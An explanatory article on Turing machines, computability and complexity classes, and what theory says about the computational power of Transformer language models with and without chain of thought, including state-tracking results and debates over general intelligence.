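# Turing machines and the limits of AI: whether present systems fall short of them, and whether they bound general intelligence and self-improvement

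## What is a Turing machine, and what makes one machine weaker than another?

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape that it can read and write. The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced it in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), where he used it to prove that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Turing called such machines "automatic machines", and the logician Alonzo Church gave them their present name in a review of the paper (De Mol, 2018, *Turing Machines*). Computer scientists still use them as the standard measure of what computers can do.

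Some writers argue that present AI systems, especially language models, are weaker than a Turing machine and so cannot be generally intelligent. Others argue that no AI could ever be stronger than a Turing machine, and that this limits how intelligent a machine can become or how far it can improve itself. People often confuse these two claims. Here "weaker" and "stronger" are technical terms that have little to do with speed or usefulness.

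### A machine with six rules

A Turing machine's tape is divided into cells, each holding one symbol or a blank. A head is positioned over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. Each rule applies to one combination of state and symbol, and specifies what the head writes, which way it moves, and which state comes next. The rules below add one to a binary number. The machine starts in the state "Seek" with its head on the leftmost digit.

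| State | Symbol read | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek | 0 | 0 | right | Seek |
| Seek | 1 | 1 | right | Seek |
| Seek | blank | blank | left | Carry |
| Carry | 1 | 0 | left | Carry |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| Carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

If the tape starts with 1011 (eleven), the head moves right over the four digits, reaches the blank and steps back. To add one, it changes the last two 1s to 0s, changes the next 0 to a 1, and stops with 1100 (twelve) on the tape. The same six rules work for a number a million digits long. A Turing machine has a finite set of rules, but its input has no maximum length.

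Adding one and multiplying need different tables of rules. But a table of rules is finite text, so it can go on a tape like any other input. Turing used this fact to design a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine along with that machine's data and carries out its steps. Universal machines can be very small. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) bases its argument about language models on a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols. A system is Turing-complete if it can compute anything that any Turing machine can, on inputs of any length. Researchers usually prove this by showing that the system can imitate a universal machine.

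Turing machines are simple devices, but they set the standard for all computers because of the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything that a step-by-step mechanical procedure can. Turing argued, according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, that his machines cover anything a person could do by following a definite method. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal notion, but every precise model of computation seriously proposed for such procedures has turned out to compute no more than a Turing machine does. The thesis is about following methods, so it does not by itself settle whether everything a human mind does amounts to following one.

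### The ladder of machines

A machine's computability class is the set of problems that its kind of machine can solve given unlimited time. The classes are separated mostly by how much memory the machines have and the order in which they can access it.

The finite automaton is at the bottom of the hierarchy. It has a fixed number of states and no other memory. It can solve parity, the problem of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, using two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switching between them at every 1. A simpler device that answers from only the last ten symbols cannot solve parity, because changing an earlier symbol changes the right answer but not those ten symbols.

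A finite automaton cannot check whether every opening bracket has a closing partner in strings of any length. For example, there are 101 possible inputs consisting of 0 to 100 opening brackets, so at least two of them must leave an automaton with 100 states in the same state. If those two inputs are 30 brackets and 70 brackets, adding 30 closing brackets to each balances the first but not the second, yet the automaton must give the same answer to both. The same argument works for any fixed number of states. A pushdown automaton can do the check because it has a stack, an unlimited pile of symbols of which only the top one is accessible. It adds a symbol for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket.

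A stack returns symbols in reverse order. A pushdown automaton can therefore check that a string is followed by its mirror image, but it cannot in general check that an input consists of the same string twice over, since the symbol it needs first lies at the bottom of the stack. A linear-space machine can do this because it can write on its tape, though only on a stretch proportional to the length of the input. It finds the middle by marking one symbol off each end in turn, then compares the two halves symbol by symbol. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) gives a practical reason to care about such differences. If jobs A, B and C must be done repeatedly and B involves waiting, a system that can handle only the simplest patterns must cycle through ABC, ABC, ABC. A more powerful system can run all the As, start the same number of Bs, and come back for the Cs, which wastes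 less time.

A Turing machine has no limit on its tape. This lets it solve problems that a linear-space machine cannot, such as deciding whether any given linear-space machine accepts a given input. On a given input, a linear-space machine has a limited number of possible combinations of state, head position and tape contents. A Turing machine can therefore simulate it and count its steps. If the count exceeds the number of combinations, the simulated machine is in a loop and will never accept. The same kind of argument as the halting proof below shows that no linear-space machine can solve this problem for all linear-space machines.

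An oracle machine is a Turing machine with an extra part, called an oracle, that gives the correct answer to some problem in a single step. With an oracle for the halting problem, it can solve problems that no ordinary Turing machine can, but nobody knows how to build one.

A laptop ranks lowest on this scale because it has a finite number of states, about 2 to the power of 128 billion if it has 16 gigabytes of memory and no outside storage. Programmers still think of it as a Turing machine, because its memory rarely runs out and they can add more. Lewandowski and colleagues make the same allowance when they call a modern computer universal "within its available resources". So anyone who calls a language model weaker than a Turing machine because its memory is finite needs to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to a laptop.

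### What no program can decide

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose somebody had written a program H that always gets this right. Then one could write a second program, D, which takes the text of a program p and does the following:

1. It runs H to find out whether p stops when p's own text is the input.
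2. If H outputs "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it either stops or loops. If it stops, H had output "runs for ever" and was wrong. If it loops, H had output "stops" and was wrong. Either way H fails on at least one input, so no such H exists. A problem like this is called undecidable, which means that no program gives the right answer on every input.

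The result rules out a single program that answers correctly in every case, but many particular cases are easy. For example, the table shows that the six-rule machine above stops on every binary number.

Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. If a property concerns what a program computes, rather than how its text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, whether a program returns zero on every input is undecidable, and so is whether two programs always give the same output. Whether a program is under a hundred lines long is decidable, because that is a fact about its text. Whether it stops within a thousand steps on a given input is also decidable, because one can run it for that many steps. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in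 *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of theorems that limit AI systems, call Rice's theorem an ideal tool for proving such limits, "within its assumptions". The qualification matters because the theorem only rules out a program that judges every program correctly, and one that does well on most of the programs people write may still be possible.

### Solvable, but not in this universe

Computability doesn't take into account how much time or memory a computation needs, and in chess that omission matters a great deal. The rules stop a game from going on forever, so in principle a program could search every line of play and find a perfect move in every position. Even a finite automaton, the weakest kind of machine in the hierarchy, could play perfectly, because a finite board has a finite number of positions and a table could list the best move for each.

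In practice nobody can build the table or finish the search. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, puts the possibilities at around 10¹²⁰, though other writers usually give that figure for the number of chess games rather than positions. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions a second. Even if each evaluation covered a whole game, a machine ten billion times as fast would need more than 10¹⁰¹ seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

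Complexity theory deals with this second kind of limit. A complexity class is the set of problems a kind of machine can solve within a stated limit on time, memory or circuit depth. The linear-space rung is also a complexity class, since it is defined by a cap on memory. Most of the obstacles programmers meet are of this kind, and they are obstacles to exact solutions. Deep Blue, for example, beat the best human player without coming near perfect chess. It skipped most lines of play and estimated the value of the positions it reached.

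### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Most current models are Transformers, a type of neural network. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, reduce such a model to a fixed function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. One run of the network from input to output is a forward pass. A simple rule then picks a token, such as the most probable one. The surrounding software appends it to the text, and the next forward pass starts from the longer text. Each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so theorists tend to compare a single pass with a circuit of limited depth, and only the whole loop with a Turing machine.

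The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can read at once. When the text outgrows it, code that Cui and colleagues call the context manager must select what goes into the window at each step. It may drop the oldest text, replace it with a summary, or fetch passages from storage, and the choice greatly affects how much the whole system can compute.

*Understanding LLM Failures* (Boman, 2026) describes a language model as a Turing machine with several tapes, including one for the input characters, one for the tokens and one for the output text. In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back before it answers, which this description treats as computation on the output tape. The description also explains some mistakes that look silly from outside. For example, a model may miscount the letters in a word because the token tape does not show individual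 letters.

### The claims to be tested

Some blog posts and lectures argue that present AI is weaker than a Turing machine. *Turing Incomplete AI*, a personal blog post, urges readers to be more aware of "the lack of Turing Completeness of modern AI models" and treats very large context windows as a way to fake persistent memory. *Why no AGI can be built with language models*, the company Logrus Global's notes on a May 2024 talk by the computer scientist Ryan Cotterell, gives a more formal argument. It defines a language model as a probability distribution over finite strings and argues that any model fitting this definition always stops, while a Turing-complete system must be able to run forever. It concludes that "no language model is Turing complete".

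The deduction is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the definition. If the probability of the token that ends the text stays low enough, or if an engineer ignores that token, the generating loop can run forever, and the running system no longer fits the definition. Always stopping would not be much of a handicap either, since some programs stop on every input and still solve problems far beyond any linear-space machine. The notes also place Transformers "much farther down" the hierarchy of machines, which would need a separate argument.

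Lewandowski and colleagues argue, to the contrary, that publicly available models, and even models with random, untrained weights, can carry out any computation when their output is fed back in as input. Cui and colleagues count many earlier papers that call Transformers Turing-complete, but object that the proofs often concern a series of ever larger models rather than the single model readers imagine. Much of the disagreement is over which system each theorem describes.

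The claim that Turing machines set a ceiling on AI is far less controversial, at least for software. An AI that runs on a digital computer is a program, and a Turing machine can simulate any program step by step. *Turing machines* (Tamburrini, 1998) describes the standard reading, which is that, given Turing's thesis, uncomputability results establish "absolute limitations of computing agents". Brcic and Yampolskiy hold that impossibility theorems limit what is possible for AI, "especially the super-intelligent one". In the best-known dissent, which concerns people rather than machines, the physicist Roger Penrose argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that human thought does something no Turing machine can do. If he is right, software cannot do everything the human mind can.

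Whether either fact bounds general intelligence depends on what general intelligence is, and there is no agreed definition. Sublime grants that there is "no strict consensus" but lists traits people expect of it, including breadth across many intellectual tasks, adaptability to new ones, creativity, common sense and long-term memory. He also describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as superintelligent, while other writers require only human-level ability. A workable definition is the ability to handle the whole range of intellectual tasks that people handle, including unfamiliar ones, about as well as a capable person does. Brcic and Yampolskiy adopt a different definition, in which intelligence is the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. That definition is an awkward fit with the Turing machine, which has unlimited time and tape.

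Even so, some writers treat Turing completeness as a requirement for general intelligence. The Logrus Global notes go straight from "not Turing complete" to "not a general-purpose reasoner". *(Train Time) Recurrence as a necessary condition for General Intelligence*, an undated page on F. Chaubard's personal site, opens by stating that AGI needs "an architecture that is 'Turing Complete'". Chaubard accepts that language models may be Turing complete when they are in use. He objects to their training, which he says fits the model to known intermediate steps, one forward pass at a time. He thinks that if humanity knew only bubble sort, a slow way to put a list in order, a model trained on worked examples of it would never come up with the much faster merge sort.

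That prediction is about what a model can learn, and a Turing-complete system might well fail to learn merge sort. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts many other sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they allege, such as that human-level language is uncomputable, that computing it would take too many resources, or that it can't be learned from a feasible amount of data. He finds that a surprisingly large number are about learning, including some that seem at first to be about computability.

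Lewandowski and colleagues argue optimistically from the link between computability and intelligence that if a computer can reason at all, then so can any universal Turing machine and any system that imitates one. Their premise is close to Brcic and Yampolskiy's starting assumption that "intelligent behavior that can achieve its goals is computable". Penrose would deny this premise, but anyone who accepts it has conceded that the limits of computability, whatever else they rule out, do not rule out general intelligence.

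## Is one pass through a language model weaker than a Turing machine?

Yes, one pass is weaker, because a Turing machine can take as many steps as a problem needs, while a forward pass takes a number of sequential steps fixed by the model's design. How much weaker depends on the precision of the model's arithmetic and, for many interesting problems, on an unproved conjecture.

A Transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a series of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which scores how relevant other tokens are to a given token and uses those scores to take a weighted average of their numbers. A small network then transforms the result at each position. A layer can process all positions at the same time, but it cannot start until the previous layer has finished. Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has 64 layers, so a pass has 64 stages whether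 the prompt holds ten tokens or ten thousand, although each stage takes more work for the longer prompt.

Designers made the Transformer easy to parallelise because the chips that train large models are fast only when they do many operations at once. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) suggests that this limits what the Transformer can compute in one pass, and that any architecture as easy to parallelise will have similar limits.

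### Circuits of constant depth

A circuit is a network of simple gates with no loops. Each gate takes some bits and outputs one, and the circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Theorists use three classes of circuit to measure what a forward pass can compute. In all three, the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, for example as its square or cube.

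- AC0 circuits have constant depth and use AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs.
- TC0 circuits also have constant depth, but add majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These make it possible to count.
- NC1 circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the input adds only a fixed number of steps.

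A single circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a problem belongs to a circuit class if a family of circuits in that class, one for each length, solves it. A simple program must also generate the circuit for any length. Without this condition, a family could solve an undecidable problem by having the right answers wired in.

Everything in AC0 is in TC0, and everything in TC0 is in NC1. AC0 is provably smaller than TC0, because no AC0 family can compute majority. Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that TC0 might even contain every problem that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

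### Why a forward pass fits inside TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a forward pass can solve only problems in TC0, provided that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. Under this assumption, going from a thousand tokens to a million only doubles the number of bits. The proof builds a circuit that imitates the Transformer piece by piece:

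1. If the prompt has n tokens, a number with 3 log₂ n bits can take only n³ values. A circuit can therefore handle any operation on a few such numbers with a lookup table, in which one AND gate recognises each possible input and OR gates assemble the output. The table is three gates deep and has polynomially many gates.
2. The circuit uses these tables to score every pair of tokens for relevance, all at the same time.
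3. To take the weighted averages, it has to add up n numbers. Circuits with majority gates can do this at constant depth.
4. Another set of tables imitates the small network at each position, and the circuit for the next layer goes on top.

If addition takes s levels of gates, a model with d layers needs a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d. The length of the prompt does not appear in the formula.

Strictly, the theorem applies to a series of models whose context window or numerical precision grows with the length of the input. Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number however long the prompt is. But the theorem limits what one pass can do even with that growth, so on long inputs a real model can do no more than the theorem allows.

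A Transformer with much more exact arithmetic would still be subject to this limit, so rounding is not the cause. In *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, Chiang (2024) showed that the bound holds even if the number of bits per number grows polynomially with the length of the prompt, which would allow a million bits per number for a prompt of a thousand tokens.

Fixing the number of bits of precision weakens a forward pass further, from TC0 to AC0, Kolaitis and Sengupta report. Rounding interferes with counting. In the common 16-bit format, 2,048 plus 1 rounds to 2,048, so a running total of ones stops there. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues found in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (2026) that a Transformer with fixed precision and no information about token positions can check whether a text contains exactly five copies of a token, but not whether it contains more copies of one token than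 of another.

### What is proved and what depends on a conjecture

The table lists some problems that one pass cannot solve exactly at every input length, and what each claim rests on.

| Problem | Precision of the model | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Parity and majority | fixed | proof |
| Planning, when plans may be extremely long | logarithmic | proof |
| The permanent, a number calculated from a grid of numbers | logarithmic | proof |
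| Tracking swaps among five objects | logarithmic | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Finding whether a formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs is true | logarithmic | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Solving systems of linear equations | logarithmic | TC0 does not contain every polynomial-time problem |

Parity, the odd-or-even problem, needs only a two-state automaton, so a fixed-precision pass fails at something one of the simplest machines can do.

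The planning result does not depend on a conjecture, because a Turing machine can solve any TC0 problem using memory that grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, and Turing machines can provably solve more problems with more memory. By the same argument, a pass is weaker than a linear-space machine, and so weaker than a Turing machine with no memory limit. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that computing the permanent lies outside a strict version of TC0, in which a program must be able to answer questions about the circuits in logarithmic time. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) showed that forward passes fall inside that version, so they cannot compute the permanent.

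All these results concern exact answers on inputs of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that a Transformer may solve the same problems easily when the input is short, and the theorems do not give the length at which a particular model will start to fail. A 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu does give such a length for one task, without relying on a conjecture. It proves that a model will fail to apply as many functions in sequence as it has layers once the prompt is long enough. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) applied the formula to real models. For the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B, the guarantee starts at a prompt length that is itself a number with more than 10³⁴ digits, so the theorem does not establish any practical limit on that model.

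### Five balls and a long list of swaps

Suppose five balls lie in a row in the order A B C D E. Swapping the balls in positions 1 and 3 gives C B A D E. Swapping positions 3 and 5 gives C B E D A, and swapping positions 2 and 4 gives C D E B A. The task is to find the final order, given a list of any number of swaps.

A finite automaton can track the order of five balls through a list of swaps. It needs 120 states, one for each possible order. But it processes the swaps one at a time, so a thousand swaps take a thousand steps.

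A circuit can do this faster by combining swaps. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, which the circuit can work out without knowing where the balls are. It can therefore combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at once, then keep combining the results in pairs until one rearrangement is left. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 rounds for about a million. NC1 allows this logarithmic growth, but a model with a fixed number of layers can't complete enough rounds when the sequence of swaps is long enough.

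Nobody has found a constant-depth method for tracking rearrangements of five objects, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in NC1, so if a TC0 circuit family could solve it, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

There is a shortcut for three objects. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) explains that it is enough to track whether the number of swaps is odd or even and how far the objects have rotated, counted in threes. TC0 circuits can do this counting at constant depth. Five is the smallest number of objects for which no such shortcut is known.

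Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, find the same structure in more ordinary tasks: following stories where people trade coins, Python programs that swap items in a list, and chess games when the notation gives only the squares a piece leaves and reaches. In their chess construction, twelve legal moves exchange two black pieces and leave the rest in place. A model that could follow every such game in one pass could also solve the five-ball problem.

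Trained Transformers seem to combine rearrangements in groups. Li and colleagues trained small models on sequences of 100 rearrangements, then overwrote parts of their internal activations to see which affected the answer. The results fitted a procedure in which each layer combines stretches twice as long as the layer before. The models were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, after which accuracy fell steeply. Depth alone probably doesn't explain the fall, because the main model, Pythia-160M, has 12 layers, enough for 4,096 rearrangements if each layer can do one round of pairing. The model seems to have learned a method that doesn't work far beyond its training lengths.

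### Recurrent and state-space networks

A recurrent network updates a list of numbers, called its state, after each token it reads, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the input. It can track the five balls by storing their current order and updating it at every swap. Merrill and colleagues show that one layer is enough for this.

In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine. The simulation stores the tape's contents in the digits of numbers inside the network. A longer tape needs more digits, so the result requires unlimited precision. With finite precision the network is a finite automaton. For example, a network whose state consists of 1,000 16-bit numbers has at most 2^16,000 states.

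So a real recurrent network is on the bottom rung of the ladder of machines, and yet it can track the five balls at any length, which a Transformer apparently can't do in one pass. On the other hand, Chiang notes that Transformers can recognise properly matched brackets, nested to any depth, which no finite automaton can do. Neither architecture is simply the stronger one. (The bracket result does assume precision that grows with the input.)

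State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, keep a running state like a recurrent network, but they use a restricted update rule that lets a chip process many tokens in parallel. Merrill and colleagues proved that this restriction puts S4 and Mamba inside TC0 too, so under the same assumption they cannot solve the five-ball problem.

They also trained the architectures on three tasks of this type and recorded how many layers each needed for over 90% accuracy. The recurrent network needed only one layer at every length they tried. On the task as hard as the five balls, Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. But they also needed more layers on an easier task that TC0 circuits can solve, so the experiment doesn't show that the TC0 limit alone was responsible. Either these architectures cannot do everything in TC0, or training fails to find the constant-depth solution.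 A modified state-space model, whose update rule depends more freely on the current token, solved all three tasks with one layer. It is not yet known whether such a model would work well at the scale of a large language model.

### Serial depth in ordinary questions

Lists of swaps are an artificial task. Kurtulush looked for signs of limited depth in standard benchmarks, and tested three open models from 2024: Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. None of them reasons in hidden text before it answers. Each model answered 800 questions from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (harder mathematics), and MMLU and ARC (multiple-choice questions, mostly about facts). It answered every question twice, once directly, in at most 32 tokens (64 for MATH), and once with its steps written out, in at most 2,048.

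On GSM8K, models got 14% to 40% of answers right when they answered directly, and 74% to 94% when they wrote out steps, depending on the model. The gap on MATH was about as large. On MMLU and ARC, writing out steps added at most 4.6 percentage points.

More interesting for the question of depth is how accuracy changed with the number of steps a problem needs, which Kurtulush estimated from calculator steps in GSM8K and from the number of equations in MATH. These are the percentages for Qwen-2.5-32B:

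| Benchmark and condition | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–6 steps | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K, steps written out | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| MATH, direct | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| MATH, steps written out | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |

The last GSM8K column covers only 14 questions, so 7.1% is one right answer, but the trend is clear without it. Memorised answers don't seem to explain the gap, because written steps still added 60 to 65 points when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the GSM8K problems.

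This is good evidence that these models can do only a little serial work before they must answer. It doesn't test the TC0 theorem, because a constant-depth circuit can easily handle a problem with eight steps, and an answer of up to 32 tokens can take 32 passes. Kurtulush concedes that the models did much more computation in total when they wrote out their steps, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that extra computation from the benefit of storing intermediate results. A fifth benchmark, of 164 programming tasks, doesn't fit the pattern. Explaining the solution first lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 74.4% to 45.7%, and nobody has established why.

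### The same computation for every token

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and critic of language models, has argued in talks and interviews that a language model uses a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it cannot work longer on a harder question. Nye and colleagues had earlier observed, in a paper quoted by Kurtulush, that a model answering in one pass "cannot adapt the amount of compute".

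For a single token this is essentially right. The amount of arithmetic varies a little, since attention compares more tokens when the text is longer, but the number of sequential steps stays the same. A 64-layer model that has to answer a yes-or-no question with its first token gets 64 layers to work out the answer, however hard the question is.

The argument does not carry over to whole answers. A model that writes a thousand tokens before answering makes a thousand passes, and each pass can build on the text from earlier ones. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output. A model can also write more for some questions than for others. In Kurtulush's experiment, the average written solution to a MATH problem grew from 558 tokens for the shallowest problems to 839 for the deepest. The correlation across individual problems was weak, at 0.22,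 so the models matched length to depth only roughly.

LeCun's remaining argument is mostly about efficiency. The model still uses as many layers to produce a comma as to produce the digit that decides the answer, and it can perform more sequential steps only by writing more text.

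## What does a model gain by writing out its intermediate steps?

A model that writes out its intermediate steps gains memory and can do more computation in sequence, because each forward pass can read the text that earlier passes produced. This is enough to simulate any Turing machine if the amount of text is unlimited. Otherwise, what the model can compute depends on how fast the allowed number of written tokens grows with the length of the input.

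### A Turing machine, one token at a time

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed how to choose a Transformer's weights so that it writes one token for each step of a Turing machine. The token records the state the machine enters, the symbol it writes and the direction its head moves. Together, the tokens form a log of changes to the tape. Attention uses this log to recover the contents of the cell under the head, so the model never writes out the whole tape.

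The six-rule machine that adds one to a binary number makes a good example. Suppose the input is 01, with the 0 in cell 1, the 1 in cell 2 and blanks after that. The model writes five tokens:

| Token | Head is on | Symbol there | Source of the symbol | What the token records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 1 | 0 | input | Seek, write 0, right |
| 2 | cell 2 | 1 | input | Seek, write 1, right |
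| 3 | cell 3 | blank | never written | Carry, write blank, left |
| 4 | cell 2 | 1 | token 2 | Carry, write 0, left |
| 5 | cell 1 | 0 | token 1 | stop, write 1, no move |

The model then writes out the answer cell by cell. Token 5 was the last to write to cell 1, so the first digit is 1. Tokens 2 and 4 both wrote to cell 2, and the later one counts, so the second digit is 0. The answer is 10, which is two in binary.

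Each forward pass has three jobs:

1. It adds up the recorded moves to find the head. Before token 4 these are right, right and left, which puts the head on cell 2.
2. It finds the most recent token that wrote to that cell, or the input symbol if there is none.
3. It looks up the rule for the current state and symbol. The table of rules is finite, so the small network at each position can store it.

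The first two jobs are difficult because attention computes averages rather than totals. A total displacement of 2 comes out as 2/10 after ten tokens and as 2/20 after twenty, so two tokens at the same cell get different numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal have the model compute 1/10 and 1/20 as well. The pairs (2/10, 1/10) and (2/20, 1/20) have the same ratio, 2 to 1, so layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed size, turns them into the same pair. Attention can then match cells exactly, and an extra term raises the score of the most recent match.

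The proof assumes that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and it makes small changes to the standard architecture. It also uses hard attention, in which only the top-scoring tokens count, whereas real models use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight. The weights are chosen by hand, so the proof doesn't show that training would produce them.

### How much each extra token buys

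Merrill and Sabharwal also worked out what a model can do when the number of written tokens is limited. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Tokens written | What the model can solve | What it cannot go beyond |
|---|---|---|
| none | some problems in TC0 | TC0 |
| about log n | no known gain on any particular problem | problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| about n | everything a finite automaton can solve, and everything a Turing machine can solve in about n steps | problems a linear-space machine can solve |
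| about n² | also, whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links | problems solvable with about n² memory |
| any polynomial in n | every problem solvable in polynomial time | the same class |

A logarithmic number of tokens is only about 20 for an input of a million tokens. A linear number is enough for the five-ball problem, which a single pass apparently can't solve at every length. The model writes the current order after each swap. Each new order depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so each pass needs little computation.

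The table rests on two general results. A model that writes t tokens can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, and a Turing machine can reproduce the model's t tokens with memory proportional to t, plus an amount logarithmic in the input length n. The machine stores the tokens written so far, computes the next forward pass, adds the new token and clears its scratch space. Producing all t tokens this way takes roughly (n + t)² steps. If t is polynomial in n, so is the number of steps, which is why the last row of the table is an exact match. Merrill and Sabharwal believe this was the first exact match between a type of Transformer and a standard complexity class.

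A polynomial number of steps can still be impractical. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, n² is ten billion steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large model that many times is probably infeasible.

The same results give lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought. If a problem needs n² cells of memory, the chain must have at least about n² tokens, and if it needs T steps, at least about the square root of T. Some of these bounds do not depend on any conjecture. For example, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that working out who wins from a given position in chess, generalised to an n-by-n board, takes exponential time, so a model cannot always find the right answer with a chain of polynomial length.

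Other lower bounds are conditional. A logarithmic number of tokens is too few to solve the one-way network problem, unless logarithmic memory is more powerful than most theorists believe. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) cites a stronger result from later work by Merrill and Sabharwal, that a model of constant depth needs at least a linear number of tokens both for this problem and for imitating finite automata in general. That result presumably rests on similar conjectures.

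### What has to grow

A Turing machine's tape is unlimited, so a Transformer that simulates one must also grow in some way. The proofs of Turing-completeness describe a scaling family, a series of models whose context window or numerical precision grows with the length of the input, rather than one deployed model. Researchers have spent several years working out which parts can stay fixed.

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) says that many of the later proofs build on a 2021 paper by Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic. Their proof used one written token per machine step, in a Transformer with separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. Merrill and Sabharwal adapted the method to the single-part design that most language models use. In both proofs the number of weights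 is fixed. The window grows with the machine's running time, because the model may need to consult any earlier token, and the precision grows with the logarithm of that time.

Li and Wang showed that a model can simulate a Turing machine with fixed weights and fixed precision, using a window that grows only with the memory the machine uses. They treat the window as a queue. At each step the model reads the oldest token, which then drops out, and adds an updated copy at the other end, so a window of s tokens can hold a tape of s cells. If a longer input needs a longer window, only the formula that encodes the distance between tokens has to change.

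This makes a large difference for long searches. Suppose a program must try every setting of 100 on-off switches to see whether any setting satisfies a formula. There are more than 10³⁰ settings, so a model that keeps its full history would need a window at least that long. With a queue, a window roughly as long as the formula is enough, though the model still has to write more than 10³⁰ tokens. Li and Wang proved that, with no limit on written tokens, a fixed-size model can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory equal to the model's window length, up to a constant factor.

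The queue is slow because moving the head one cell to the left means copying the whole tape round again. On a million-cell tape, one machine step can take about a million tokens. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces this by using several queues. The number of tokens per step then grows as a power of the memory, and the exponent can be made as small as desired with enough attention heads and layers. With an exponent of one third, a million-cell tape would need about 100 tokens per step, ignoring constant factors.

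The proofs described so far all use hard attention. Softmax attention spreads some weight over every token, so it is hard to pick out one tape cell from a long log. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, avoided the problem by simulating a counter machine, which has no tape, only a few counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. A counter machine is as powerful as a Turing machine. Softmax attention is good at counting, and the model can calculate each counter's value from the number of times each kind of token has appeared.

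For example, to check whether a text has an even number of a's, the model keeps writing "subtract two" tokens while the number of a's minus twice the number of these tokens is above zero. For six a's, it writes three tokens, reaches zero and accepts. For five, it goes from 1 to −1 and rejects.

Counts don't contain the order of the letters, so the model also needs information about the distances between tokens. To represent the order as a number, it writes filler tokens until the length of the text, in binary, shows where each letter occurs. For an input of 20 letters, this takes more than two million tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that the window grows exponentially with the running time of the simulated Turing machine, and the precision grows linearly with that running time.

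The distance information matters in training as well as in the proof. Jiang and colleagues trained small models to follow counter machines for tasks such as recognising prime numbers written in binary. The training inputs were up to 100 tokens long. Models with the distance information scored 100% on inputs of up to 300 tokens, while models without it scored below 1% on anything longer than their training inputs.

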